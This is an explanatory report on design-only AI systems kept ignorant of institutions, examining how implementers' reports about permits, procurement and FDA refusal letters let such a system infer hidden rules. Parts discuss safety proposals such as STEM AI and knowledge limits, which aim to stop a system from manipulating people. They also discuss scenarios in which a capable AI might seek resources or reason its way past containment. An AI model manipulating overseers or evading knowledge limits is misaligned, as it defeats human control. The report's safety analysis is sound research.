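# What a Design-Only AI Can Learn About Institutions from the People Who Build Its Designs

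## What is a design-only AI, and why keep it ignorant of institutions?

A design-only AI is a system that produces designs and takes no action in the world itself. It might produce drawings for a bridge, a parts list for a pump or the layout of a power plant, and people decide whether to build them. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent harm from advanced AI, have proposed several systems close to this description. Some of these proposals would also limit what the system knows. It would learn physics and engineering, but as little as possible about people and the organisations they run.

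An implementer is a person or organisation that tries to get one of the AI's designs approved, bought and built, such as a contractor or a town's electricity company. When implementers run into trouble, they tell the AI about it because they want a better design. Implementer feedback is anything they report about what happened to a design. The revision loop is the cycle of design, attempt, report and redesign.

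In *The Platform*, the engineer Eric Drexler divides the making of complex systems into design, development, production, deployment and adaptation. A design-only AI would do the design and leave the rest to implementers. The boundary is not sharp, however, because adaptation, in Drexler's account, means changing a system in light of experience, and choosing what to change is also design. So when problems arise on site, implementers would send work back to the AI.

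### Institutions and the limits they set

In this report, an institution is a lasting set of formal and informal rules together with the bodies that apply them, such as a permit office or a procurement regime (the rules under which public bodies buy things). This definition adapts one from economics. In *Institutions*, North (1991) described institutions as "humanly devised constraints" on political, economic and social life, and included customs and codes of conduct alongside laws and property rights. In *Institutions and the Performance*, North distinguished the rules of the game from organisations, which he called the players. This report's definition includes both because a designer usually encounters them in the same refusal letter.

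An institutional constraint is a limit on acceptable designs that comes from an institution and not from physics. British electricity rules include a formal example. A solar farm or battery that wants to join a local network in England or Wales may need a Transmission Impact Assessment, a study of how the project would affect the national transmission grid. The threshold used to be 1 megawatt (MW). On 12 May 2025 the energy regulator, Ofgem, approved a higher one in *Connection and Use of System Code (CUSC) CMP446* (2025). The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs the assessments, explained in *Streamlining the connection of Distributed Generation projects* (2025) that most projects from 1 MW to 5 MW could now skip the study, including 337 already in the queue. Some areas kept the old limit because their networks were already under strain. In most places, the regulator's decision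 removed the study requirement for a 3 MW solar farm without any change to cables or transformers.

Informal practice can constrain a designer just as much. The National Fire Chiefs Council's *Grid Scale Battery Energy Storage System planning* (2022) suggested a standard minimum of 6 metres between battery units, unless suitable design features justified less. This was only guidance, and planners have no legal duty to consult fire services on these applications. The guidance still appeared in planning decisions. In *Grid Scale Energy Storage System Planning Guidance* (2024), the developers' trade group, the Electricity Storage Network, complained of "inappropriate use" and cited a local decision at Cleve Hill that a developer had overturned on appeal.

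The trade group has an interest in looser spacing, but the fire chiefs took up the same point. Their replacement guidance, NFCC's *Grid scale energy storage system planning* (2025), tells planners not to treat 6 metres as mandatory and accepts gaps as small as 0.914 metres where tests show that fire does not spread between cabinets. A perfect simulation of a lithium fire would give a safe distance for a particular container, but it would not produce the figure of 6 metres for containers in general or show that some planners treat a suggestion as a rule.

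### The proposals behind the idea

The proposal closest to a design-only AI kept ignorant of institutions is STEM AI (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes training a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics. During training, developers use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, to check that it is not thinking about anything outside that sandbox. The purpose is to avoid modelling humans, because a system without a detailed model of human behaviour should be much less able to trick people.

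Hubinger expects that the best possible STEM AI, in the limit of training, would have goals that conflict with those of humans, but he hopes that confinement would stop such goals from arising in practice. Confinement alone does not guarantee this, because a model that considers only its sandbox could still create other models that consider the world outside it. STEM AI might fold proteins or cure diseases, but it could not help researchers make other AI systems safe, since its own safety depends on never thinking about people. Hubinger worries that it could speed up technology while safety research falls behind.

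Something like the training half of this proposal already exists, but for scientific reasons. Shirley Ho's Polymathic AI team at the Flatiron Institute builds large models for science, including one called Walrus. Simons Foundation's *Building an AI That Understands the Universe* (2026) reports that the team took this approach because models that learn from text, web images and videos are not grounded in physical reality. Any ignorance of people in the team's models is at most a by-product of addressing that problem.

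In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler argues that even a superintelligent system could safely provide design and planning services. In the system he describes, an interface discusses with clients what they want, and another component turns the answers into technical specifications. The core then generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against objectives and constraints. A shared library stores new designs for reuse. Products that pass screening may go into use, and the resulting "application experience" informs later designs.

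That last step is a revision loop, written into the architecture from the start. Drexler also wants the designer to be well informed, with strong models of what people approve and disapprove of, so that the system includes the features people expect and drops options with bad side effects. The safety is supposed to come from the division of labour, because each component has a bounded task and none has the job of optimising the state of the world. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from the non-agentic AI developer LawZero, takes a related line. The system's central component, the Predictor, is never trained to act in the world but is meant to model it as accurately as possible, presumably including institutions such as permit offices.

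So a ban on acting does not bring ignorance with it. Anyone who wants both has to argue for the ignorance separately.

### The argument for withholding institutional knowledge

None of these proposals singles out permit offices or procurement rules as dangerous knowledge. The argument for withholding them extends the argument against human models, and it is short:

1. Acting on the world at scale runs through permits, suppliers and regulators.
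2. A system that cannot model those bodies is worse at steering them.
3. Ignorance of institutions therefore adds a margin of safety.

The opening premise is hard to dispute for anything large and physical. It also explains why a ban on direct action may not be enough. Drexler grants that an AI that only gives advice still affects the world through its clients' actions, which blurs the line between adviser and agent. A harmful design does damage after somebody has approved, bought and built it, and somebody could stop it at each of those steps.

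The premise about steering draws on Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They argue that a good psychological model of humans makes it much easier to manipulate people or hide intentions from them, and that only a small design change separates a system that models people accurately from one that manipulates them. They don't support this argument with measurements, and it applies imperfectly to institutions. Knowing that containers must stand 6 metres apart would barely help a system influence a fire officer. Knowing what evidence the officer accepts, who can overrule the decision and how long an appeal takes would help it more. The premise therefore looks plausible for knowledge of how institutions decide, but weak for a bare list of limits.

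The conclusion depends heavily on the word "cannot". Current safety work does include limiting what models know. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) discusses machine unlearning, the removal of chosen knowledge from a trained model, as a way to make models safer at the loss of some good uses. Its examples include knowledge of biological hazards, which an engineer can usually do without. But an engineer who doesn't know the planning rules will keep producing designs that nobody is allowed to build.

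*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a stricter standard. The paper is about the structured arguments developers use to show that a system is safe enough to use. One type of claim in such an argument is that the system is "knowledge-limited", meaning that it can neither access *nor infer* information beyond its authorised domain. Careful selection of training data supports the claim about access but does much less to support the claim about inference, since a system may work out what nobody taught it.

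*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) considers a version of this worry, that a superintelligence could reason its way to new knowledge without running experiments. It replies that conclusions reached by reasoning become knowledge only once somebody confirms them. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, for example, but did not detect it until 2012. This is a fair point about a sealed system, but a design-only AI with implementers is not sealed, because every attempt to build one of its designs is an experiment on the surrounding institutions, and the implementers bring back the result.

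### Shah's doubt

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, doubts the whole path. He debated it in February 2021 with Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Rob Bensinger published the transcript that August (*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*). Garrabrant argued that AI might be able to do powerful scientific work without modelling humans, that this might be safer, and that it might be enough to secure a good outcome. He didn't claim that all three were likely to be true, but he thought the chance was high enough to deserve much more attention. His main reason was that, with years of effort, overseers might learn to tell whether a system was thinking about physics or about people, whereas he had no such hope that they could tell innocent thinking about people from manipulation.

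Shah was a little more pessimistic about each part of the conjunction, but the larger disagreement was over the alternative. He thought people could oversee an AI's reasoning well enough to cut the risk substantially, and a system learns about its overseers from that kind of oversight. In his later summary, he thought it much less likely that a plausible path to success involves very little human modelling, but he agreed that it is worth pushing AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

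Shah mostly accepted that ignorance of people would prevent a successful betrayal by a system somewhat smarter than humans, but he did not accept this for a vastly smarter one. If such a system had goals, it might want more resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world and the humans in it, and it could learn quickly. Garrabrant replied that he did not want to rely on the approach forever.

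In their conversation, Shah observed that if people train a system only on its results, the results can be fairly independent of humans, whereas feedback on *how* the system reached them carries much more information about people. That seems right for a physics problem, such as whether a beam holds. But whether a battery gets built depends on officials, suppliers and lenders, so even an implementer who reports only results is reporting human decisions. Kumar and Garrabrant add that seemingly neutral tasks reveal a little about the people who set them. For example, a request for a town's battery implies that the town exists.

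### A battery for a town

An invented case makes the difficulty concrete. A town asks a design-only AI for a battery installation to support its grid. The system knows electrochemistry, heat flow, power electronics and structural engineering, and its developers have kept everything about institutions out of its training. It proposes rows of battery containers 3 metres apart, an inverter (the device that converts the batteries' direct current to the grid's alternating current), a transformer and a total output of 8 MW. The town's implementers set to work, and four reports come back:

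1. The fire authority refuses a permit. The containers stand 3 metres apart, and it wants 6.
2. The builder has swapped the inverter for another model, because the utility accepts only models on its list.
3. The tender for the transformer has failed, because the project's funding requires domestic manufacture.
4. The grid operator objects to 8 MW, because anything above 5 MW needs a long study.

The town's rules are tidier than real ones, and its fire authority can refuse permits, which British fire services cannot do. But the spacing and the 5 MW threshold have the British counterparts described above.

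The reports show no engineering mistake. Containers that had passed the right fire tests could stand 3 metres apart, which is 2 metres more than the British fire chiefs' current guidance requires. The original inverter may convert current well. The grid operator has asked for a study of the 8 MW connection but has not found that the network cannot carry it. A better physics simulator would not have predicted any of the four objections.

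Yet the system has to respond to them, or the town gets no battery. It can move the containers apart, choose an inverter from the list, specify a transformer that a domestic factory makes and cut the output to 5 MW. To do so, it must use facts about a fire authority, a utility, a funding programme and a grid operator, which were absent from its training and reached it only through the revision loop.

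## What do implementers' reports reveal?

Each of the four reports from the town is only a sentence or two long, but it mixes several kinds of information. Five layers are worth separating:

1. The verdict: whether somebody accepted the design.
2. The part at fault: the feature that caused the trouble.
3. The reason: why that feature was unacceptable.
4. The remedy: a change that would make it acceptable.
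5. The authority: who decided, and under what rule or power.

Verdict-only feedback contains only the verdict. Reasoned feedback also includes the fault, the reason or the remedy, and a system generally needs fewer reasoned reports to find a rule. All four of the town's reports are reasoned, but they leave out different information.

| Report | Verdict | Part at fault | Reason | Remedy | Authority |
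|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit denial | Refused | Container spacing | Missing | 6 metres | Fire authority; no rule named |
| Vendor substitution | None | Inverter | Not on the utility's list | A listed model | Utility, through its list |
| Failed procurement | No purchase | Transformer | Funding requires domestic manufacture | Implied: a domestic model | Funding programme; no clause named |
| Regulatory objection | Objection | Output of 8 MW | More than 5 MW needs a long study | Implied: 5 MW, or the study | Grid operator; no rule named |

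### Refused permits and correction rounds

The fire authority gave no reason. It may fear that fire will spread from one container to the next, or it may want room for crews and hoses. A fire test of the kind that Britain's fire chiefs now accept might address the first concern, but it would not address the second. A system given only the figure of 6 metres can comply with it but has no way to tell whether there was another option.

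The refusal also implies, though nobody wrote it down, that the town has a body that can stop the project and that its staff check distances on site plans. It is weaker evidence that they accepted everything else on the plan, because a reviewer who finds one serious fault may stop looking.

*An Agentic AI System for Roof Design Compliance* (Nawari and Lawal, 2026) describes reviewers who mark up PDF drawings by hand and send them back, often more than once, before they issue a permit. The reviewers must compare several codes, interpret ambiguous provisions and use professional judgement under time pressure. A correction may therefore record one reviewer's reading of a rule on one day, which is useful to know but is not the same as the rule.

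The files that build up over these rounds can reveal more than any single comment. Arizona State University's *Building Permit Review* examined real permit packages for pools and spas in Scottsdale, where plans had to meet city, county, state and federal standards. The PDFs contained reviewers' corrections, revision histories and approval stamps from separate departments. In some packages, fence details appeared only in later versions.

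If an implementer sent a design-only AI the whole package, the stamps would show which departments check a pool. A fence added in a later version of the plan would suggest that a reviewer had asked for one, even if the comment was missing. But some of Scottsdale's files lacked the first version of the plan, and without it neither a person nor an AI can tell what the reviewers changed.

### A rule learned without a refusal

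The builder knew about the utility's list and replaced the town's original inverter before anyone could reject it, in effect applying the utility's rule on the utility's behalf.

The town's builder explained the swap, so the AI learned the rule directly. Suppose the builder had written only that it fitted model B in place of model A. That single report would be weak evidence of a rule, since model A may have been out of stock or model B may have been cheaper. But suppose builders on ten projects replace inverters from five manufacturers, always with one of the same three models, and only in one utility's service area. A list of approved models would explain that pattern much better than a shortage or a discount would.

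The AI would then have learned an institutional constraint without a single verdict. It would also know three models that work, because those projects went ahead. It still would not know how a manufacturer gets a model onto the list, or whether the utility would have refused the others, since cautious builders may avoid parts that the utility would have accepted.

A rule in medicine could show up in the same way. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a drug, has a template letter for factories that do badly in an inspection. The letter is close to verdict-only feedback, because the agency tells the factory that its compliance with manufacturing rules is unacceptable but lists no faults. The agency also warns that it may withhold approval of any pending application that names the factory.

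A company that receives this news has a reason to move production before the agency refuses anything. If a design-only AI had specified both a drug and the factory, and three companies then reported moving production elsewhere, the AI could suspect a problem with the factory even though the drug had not changed. A price rise would produce the same pattern, so the AI would need another fact to tell the two apart, such as that the companies had moved only the drugs still awaiting approval.

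### Failed tenders

A failed tender is harder to interpret, because it may not involve a decision to refuse anything. The town's implementers blamed the requirement for domestic manufacture, which does exist in the example, but a tender fails because of the rules and the market together. Perhaps no domestic factory makes a transformer of that rating, or one does but has no free capacity until next year, or it bid above the price limit. The AI could respond to the first problem by changing the rating, but a new design would do little about a factory's lack of capacity.

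Companies that decide not to bid do not have to say why, so the implementer may have to guess. The guess reaches the AI in the same form as a fact.

A lack of money can also block a remedy that a regulator has specified. Pink Sheet's *Complete Response Letters* reports that the FDA required a new trial of Saol's drug for an ultra-rare disease, but the company cannot finance it. Saol hopes that its 12 years of collaboration with the agency will help it find another way forward. If Saol reported this to an AI that had designed the drug, the AI would learn about the company's finances and its belief that a long relationship with a regulator can help, but nothing new about the drug.

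### Letters from a drug regulator

The town's grid operator gave a threshold and a reason for its objection, but did not say whether an 8 MW battery would pass the study. Regulators often write much more. When the FDA refuses a drug application, it sends a complete response letter. *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications*, in the online federal code (eCFR), requires this letter to describe all the specific deficiencies the agency has identified. The agency recommends a remedy only "when possible", so the company may not learn how to fix them.

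The FDA used to send either an "approvable" or a "not approvable" letter. The Federal Register rule *Applications for Approval to Market a New Drug* (2008) replaced both with the complete response letter. A designer could once learn something about how close a drug had come to approval even if the company reported only which letter it had received, but now the designer needs the letter's contents.

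Many of the permitted grounds for refusal concern the drug, such as a lack of evidence that it works. But the agency may also refuse an application because the factory has not registered with it or because the company won't let inspectors in, and even a perfect model of chemistry and the human body would not predict either refusal.

A letter to Accord BioPharma about a biologic, a medicine that comes from living cells or organisms, contains all five layers. According to the summary in Global Key Solutions' *FDA CRL*, they are as follows:

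- The verdict is that the agency cannot approve the application in its present form.
- The parts at fault are the factory and the product's microbiology.
- The reason is that inspectors found deficiencies at the factory. The published letter hides the details about microbiology.
- The remedy is to resolve the deficiencies and send in the factory's response to Form 483, on which inspectors list their observations. The agency may then inspect again.
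- The authority is the FDA, acting on an application for a biologics licence.

The agency also withheld its comments on the labels until the company had dealt with the other problems. When a company's data are inadequate, the agency may send a refusal before conducting inspections or reviewing the labels. A system that took silence about a feature as acceptance would be wrong in both cases.

The authority layer can be much richer than it is in this summary. *FDA's Warning Letter 320-26-28 (2025)* lists the regulations that a drug factory in St Louis had broken and the section of the law that made its products "adulterated". The agency sent the letter after an inspection, not to refuse an application. In this legal sense, a product is adulterated if the methods or controls behind it fall short of the manufacturing rules, so the agency did not need to find anything wrong with the product itself.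 A system that read the letter would learn that a drug's legal status depends partly on how it is made, and where to find the rules that apply to other factories.

Even a full letter leaves out part of the exchange. Under the regulation, reviewers are supposed to raise easily corrected problems promptly during the review, by phone, letter or meeting. After a refusal, the company can also ask for a meeting to discuss what to do next. The people who attend may know much more about what the agency wants than is in the letter, and they may pass that on too.

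### From private letters to public ones

For years the FDA treated these letters as confidential, so usually only the company that received a refusal could learn from it. In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 of the letters, dated from 2020 to 2024. Marty Makary, its commissioner at the time, said drug developers had been "playing a guessing game". Other companies could now learn from the letters, as could any AI system that read them.

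Every letter in the batch concerned an application that the agency had since approved, so the batch was not a fair sample of refusals. A system that learned only from these letters would learn only about faults that companies had repaired. Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA's CRLs reveal 74% of applications rejected for quality, manufacturing issues* (2025) counted quality or manufacturing issues in 150 of 202 letters. The selection may have raised that share, since a company can probably fix a factory more easily than a drug that does not work.

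In September 2025 the FDA added 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications to its public database and promised to publish future letters promptly. BioSpace reported in *FDA Drops Another Cache of Heavily Redacted Rejection Letters* that many of the 89 were heavily redacted. The FDA explains on the database's page, *Complete Response Letters*, that it removes trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

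The policy has been unstable since then. The agency paused publication in April 2026, after a law firm petitioned it on behalf of an unnamed drug company. The petition asked the agency to give companies more say in the process and to redact all confidential information. The agency resumed publication on 10 July with 14 letters by Fierce Biotech's count, or 16 according to *FDA resumes CRL releases, citing ‘commitment to transparency’* (BioCentury, 2026). In November, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported an apparent second pause.

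Gabriela Lenarczyk, who studies bioscience law at the University of Copenhagen, described refusals as "a source of regulatory knowledge" in an interview for *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026). Without the FDA's letters, she said, developers rely mainly on companies' own statements, which may be accurate but are selective.

### What companies leave out

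*Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (Lurie and colleagues, 2015) measured how selective those statements are. It covered all 61 applications for which the FDA's drug centre first issued a complete response letter between August 2008 and June 2013. Of these, 48 were new drug applications and 13 were for biologics (Karst and Torrente, 2015, *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions*). The researchers divided each letter, and any press release that followed it, into separate statements, sorted these into seven domains and 64 subdomains, and checked which ones matched.

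The letters contained 687 statements, and the press releases matched 93 of them, or 14%. In 24 of the 61 cases, the company's announcements gave the public none of the agency's points, because the company either issued no press release (11 cases) or issued one that matched nothing in the letter (13 cases). Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, and only one of the related press releases mentioned this.

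The FDA often cites another figure from the same study, which found that companies' press releases left out 85% of the agency's concerns about safety and efficacy. The releases matched 30 of the 191 statements about efficacy and 22 of the 150 about safety, leaving 289 of 341 unmatched. The FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) repeats the figure to support publishing the letters. The agency has an interest in the comparison, and several of the study's authors worked there, but the gap is too wide for a few debatable matches to explain.

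Companies disclosed even less at an earlier stage, when the FDA decides whether an application is complete enough to review. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) examined 103 letters in which the agency declined to start a review. Companies revealed that they had received a letter in only 16 cases, and they disclosed just 35 of the 644 reasons in the letters.

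An implementer who asks for a new design wants it to succeed and has good reason to describe the fault in the last one, whereas a company writing to investors may want to protect its share price. The 85% figure therefore doesn't estimate how much implementers would withhold from an AI, but it does show how little of a detailed refusal may be passed on when the person relaying it has other interests.

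Implementers have other interests too. A contractor may not want to admit that its own paperwork was late, and a confidentiality agreement may cover a supplier's prices. An implementer may also leave out whatever seems irrelevant to the design. Lurie and colleagues' results suggest what implementers might keep. Of the 32 letters that called for a new trial, 19 had a matching statement in a press release, a much higher rate than for statements about safety or efficacy. This may be only because investors care about the cost of a trial. But people who summarise a refusal may also tend to keep what has to happen next and leave out the reasons.

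### How partial reports mislead

Suppose the town's fire authority had objected to the narrow access road as well as the spacing. The contractor, which planned the road, reports only the spacing. The AI moves the containers 6 metres apart, and the authority refuses the permit again. The AI knows of two refusals but only one fault, so it may conclude that 6 metres was not enough and try 9. The battery would then take up more land, and a fire engine still couldn't reach it.

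A false explanation can last longer than an omission. Suppose a builder swaps the specified inverter for another model to get a discount, then tells the AI that the utility insisted on the change. In fact, the utility has no list of approved inverters. The AI specifies the builder's model from then on, and the utility accepts every project, which seems to confirm the rule. If the AI had wrongly believed that the utility would accept any inverter, a refusal might soon have corrected it. A false rule that is too strict leads to no refusals, so the AI would discover the mistake only if it proposed a different inverter or someone told it the truth.

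Reports from several implementers would expose some of these errors. Another contractor, with no responsibility for the road, might mention that it was too narrow. But more reports help less when their writers share a motive. If every builder in the region gets the same discount and blames the utility, each new report will make the list look more real.

The most direct correction is to give the AI the original refusal instead of the implementer's account of it. In the road case, this would restore the missing fault. But an original letter may also contain the officer's name, the legal basis for the decision and the appeal procedure, the kind of knowledge the developers wanted to keep from the system.

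## How can a system work out a hidden rule from rejected designs?

The simplest method is elimination. The system lists the rules an institution might be applying, checks each one against the latest report, and discards those that could not have produced it. It repeats this after each new report, so the remaining rules fit every report so far. The system needs a record of past designs and their results, and a list of candidate rules that includes the true one, but it needs no prior knowledge of permit offices.

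### Ten verdicts or one letter

Suppose the town's AI doesn't know that the grid operator objects to anything above 5 MW, and the implementers report only whether the operator accepts each design. The AI considers 1,024 possible limits, from 0.01 MW to 10.24 MW in steps of 0.01 MW. If the operator accepts a design, the limit is at least that design's output, and if the operator objects, the limit is lower. The AI learns fastest by choosing each output so that the operator would accept it under half of the remaining limits and object under the other half.

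| Design | Output | Verdict | Limits still possible | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.13 MW | Objection | 0.01 to 5.12 MW | 512 |
| 2 | 2.57 MW | Accepted | 2.57 to 5.12 MW | 256 |
| 3 | 3.85 MW | Accepted | 3.85 to 5.12 MW | 128 |
| 4 | 4.49 MW | Accepted | 4.49 to 5.12 MW | 64 |
| 5 | 4.81 MW | Accepted | 4.81 to 5.12 MW | 32 |
| 6 | 4.97 MW | Accepted | 4.97 to 5.12 MW | 16 |
| 7 | 5.05 MW | Objection | 4.97 to 5.04 MW | 8 |
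| 8 | 5.01 MW | Objection | 4.97 to 5.00 MW | 4 |
| 9 | 4.99 MW | Accepted | 4.99 to 5.00 MW | 2 |
| 10 | 5.00 MW | Accepted | 5.00 MW | 1 |

Ten verdicts are enough because halving 1,024 candidates ten times leaves one, and doubling the number of candidates adds only one more verdict. But if a letter states that anything above 5 MW needs a long study, the system learns the rule from a single design.

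Halving works here because the limits have an order, so an objection to 5.13 MW also counts against 6 MW and 7 MW. A list of approved inverters has no such order. If the utility accepts exactly one of 1,024 models and the AI has no clue which, each refusal rules out only one model, and the AI may need 1,023 refusals to find the right one. So how much the AI can learn from a bare verdict depends on the kind of rule behind it.

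### Why real projects make poor tests

Implementers want designs that pass, so no town will want a 2.57 MW battery just because it would make a good second test. Suppose that after the objection to 8 MW, the AI proposes a cautious 4 MW and the operator accepts. The limit could still be anything from 4.00 to 7.99 MW, which leaves 400 candidates. If the AI now treats 4 MW as the limit, every later 4 MW battery will pass and the AI will learn nothing from them. Each town will also go without 1 MW that it could have had.

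Psychologists have studied this habit since 1960, when Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule. He asked them to find the rule by proposing other triples. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Many people guessed a narrower rule, such as even numbers going up by two, and then tried triples like 8, 10, 12, which fit both rules. Only six of the 29 got the rule right with their first answer.

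Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave eleven language models a similar game with up to 45 yes-or-no tests. The models often proposed triples that fitted their current guess, and models that did this more often tended to succeed less often. The six models that reasoned at length before answering found the rule in 42% of games on average. Prompts that pushed them to look for counterexamples raised this to 56%.

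Which tests can expose a wrong guess depends on whether the guess is too narrow or too broad. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) explains this using a game in which models had to discover a hidden category, such as animals, after seeing three examples from a narrower one, such as vertebrates. If a model's guess is too narrow, every example that fits the guess also fits the hidden category, so the model can discover its mistake only by testing an example that doesn't fit the guess. If the guess is too broad, testing examples that fit it can reveal the mistake. The best of the 12 models, GPT-5.2-Chat, succeeded in 75% of games, and models that mostly tried to confirm their guesses did worse.

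This is why an overcautious belief, such as a 4 MW limit or the imaginary list of inverters, can outlast one that is too loose. A prompt could encourage the AI to try 4.5 MW, but somebody would have to agree to submit a design that might be rejected, and pay for the delay if it was.

Delay is a problem even for a system that tests well. If each verdict took three months, the ten in the table would take two and a half years. A design may also break several rules at once. The town's first design broke four, but from a bare refusal the AI would have learned only that at least one feature was wrong, and there are 15 possible combinations of one or more wrong features among four.

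Many projects running in parallel can restore much of the speed. Suppose 31 towns under the same grid operator submit batteries with evenly spaced outputs. Those outputs divide the 1,024 candidates into 32 groups, and the verdicts show which group contains the limit. A second round of 31 finds the limit itself. This takes 62 verdicts instead of ten, but only six months instead of thirty.

Nobody would have to plan the tests, because towns of different sizes want different outputs. If four towns asked for 3, 4.5, 5.5 and 8 MW, one round of verdicts would place the limit between 4.50 and 5.49 MW. This works only if all the towns face the same rule and all their reports reach the same system, or at least a shared record.

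### How much a reason is worth

Verdicts are the least informative of the five layers of a report, and learning theory gives some idea of what the other four add. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) defines a problem in which an agent repeatedly acts and receives feedback in words. Each action also has a reward, a number for how good it was, but the agent never sees it.

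The agent works with hypotheses, which are descriptions of the problem complete enough to determine how good each action is and what feedback it would attract. The agent also has a verifier, which checks whether a piece of feedback contradicts a hypothesis. A hypothesis that passes may still be false, but nothing has ruled it out yet, as with the candidates in the 5 MW table.

Xu and colleagues measure how hard such a problem is with the transfer eluder dimension. This is the length of the longest sequence of designs in which, for each new design, at least two hypotheses fit the feedback on all the earlier designs but disagree noticeably about how good the new one is. If the dimension is small, a few reports are enough to determine the value of every other design, but if it is large, the system can keep getting unexpected feedback for a long time.

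"Transfer" refers to using evidence that comes as words to answer a question about reward. The older eluder dimension uses rewards for both the evidence and the question. The paper proves that, by these measures, learning from words is no harder than learning from rewards, as long as the words let the agent tell apart any two hypotheses that predict different rewards.

It can be much easier. The paper's main example is a problem with L steps and S options at each step, where only one sequence of options is right. A simplified version of the town's battery has the same structure. The four steps are choosing the spacing, the inverter, the transformer and the output. Each step has ten options, only one of which is acceptable, so L is 4 and S is 10.

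| Feedback | Growth | With L = 4 and S = 10 | Matching implementer report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether every step is right | S^L | 10,000 | "They refused it." |
| The first wrong step | S × L | 40 | "They stopped at the inverter." |
| A correction of the first wrong step | L | 4 | "The inverter has to be model B." |
| All the right steps | Constant | 1 | A full set of drawings for an approved battery |

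These are orders of growth, not exact numbers of designs. In the simplified town, the AI would need at most 10,000, 37, 5 and 2 designs respectively, including the one that passes. With only verdicts, it may have to try every combination. If it is told which feature failed first, it can settle the spacing before moving on to the inverter, so it gets at most nine refusals per feature. With corrections, it gets at most one per feature.

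The gap between the rows widens as designs gain features. With ten features instead of four, the first row would rise to ten billion, but the second only to 100 and the third to 10.

Real reports do not always fit one row. All four of the town's reports state or imply a remedy, so they belong with the corrections. The US drug regulator's refusal letters, which list every deficiency found, are better than a report of only the first wrong step. An AI that learned all of a design's wrong features at once could change them together, and would need at most ten designs in the simplified town.

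Xu and colleagues also built HELiX, an algorithm that uses elimination to choose what to do next. In the version for language models, the model writes several hypotheses that fit the feedback so far and proposes the best action under each. It then scores every action under every hypothesis. If one action is best under all of them, the system takes it, since further investigation could not change the choice. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest score under any hypothesis.

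The researchers tested HELiX with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two games. In Battleship, the model had 20 shots to sink three hidden ships and was told whether each shot hit and which ship it hit. In Minesweeper, it had 20 turns to uncover all the safe squares, and each revealed square showed how many mines were next to it. The researchers compared HELiX with the same model writing one chain of reasoning and one action per turn. HELiX generally earned more reward in both games but used about four times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

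The experiment supports considering several hypotheses at once, but it doesn't test the table above, because both methods received the same feedback. A strategy that does well at Battleship could draw many objections in a permit office. An AI that received only verdicts and always proposed the highest output not yet ruled out would start at 10.24 MW, then try 10.23 MW, and receive 524 objections before it reached 5 MW.

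### Refuting a guess or naming the rule

Li, Jiang and Li (2026), in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, study a problem closer to the town's, in which an acceptable answer must satisfy several hidden requirements at once. They distinguish two uses of a feedback message, which may refute a guess the system is testing and may also name a requirement the system has missed.

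If rejection messages can only show that a guess is wrong, the number of designs the system must submit grows with H, the number of candidate rules, because the system has to work through the list blindly. If messages can name rules, the number grows with K/p, where K is the number of true rules and p is the minimum chance that the system extracts a missing rule from a message that exposes a wrong guess. With 1,000 candidates, four true rules and a p of one half, H is 1,000 and K/p is 8. Both figures leave out constants and the number of tests per guess, so they compare growth rates but don't predict how many designs a town would submit.

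A named rule may still be wrong, since the user may have been vague or the system may have misread the message. Their algorithm, TRACE, therefore treats a name as a suggestion and tests it before relying on it:

1. Start with no accepted rules.
2. Pick a candidate rule, giving priority to any that earlier feedback has named.
3. Produce an answer that satisfies this candidate and all the rules accepted so far, and collect feedback on it.
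4. If the feedback contradicts any of those rules, set the candidate aside and pick another.
5. If a fixed number of answers pass without a contradiction, accept the candidate for good and look for the next rule.

A complaint about something else does not contradict the rule being tested. If the town's AI is testing a 6-metre spacing and the report is about an inverter that is not on the list, the AI should add the inverter rule to its suggestions and keep testing the spacing.

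In a sample run with film recommendations, the hidden rules were TV shows, the 1980s and sport, and there were 36 candidates. TRACE first guessed films. The simulated user replied that the recommendations were not all TV shows, not exclusively about sport and not from the 1980s, which refuted the guess and named all three rules. TRACE then tested each rule on 15 sets of recommendations before accepting it, so 45 of the run's 46 rounds were spent confirming rules that the user's first reply had named.

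A simulated film fan can tolerate this, but a fire authority would not review 15 battery layouts to confirm one distance. With a single test per candidate, TRACE needed only 4.4 rounds on average and still succeeded for 65% of users. A system that gets its verdicts slowly would probably have to accept a lower success rate in exchange for fewer rounds.

The main experiment used 100 simulated users to compare TRACE with ways of prompting a language model that was given the same extracted names. Each method had to arrive at a list of three titles that satisfied the user. TRACE succeeded for 73% of users within 20 outputs and 86% within 60, while the best prompting methods succeeded for 42% and 48%, respectively.

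Those figures slightly overstate TRACE's advantage over language models. The prompting methods ran on Qwen3-4B, a small model, while TRACE used no language model for this task. It read the feedback with hand-written patterns, which worked because the simulated users spoke in templates. Li and colleagues also tested a version of TRACE that used only refutations. When they replaced its pattern-based check for contradictions with the small language model, the share of runs in which the user accepted any list fell from 57% to 21%. Reading messages correctly was a large part of the problem, and letters from regulators do not follow the templates that made this easier for TRACE.

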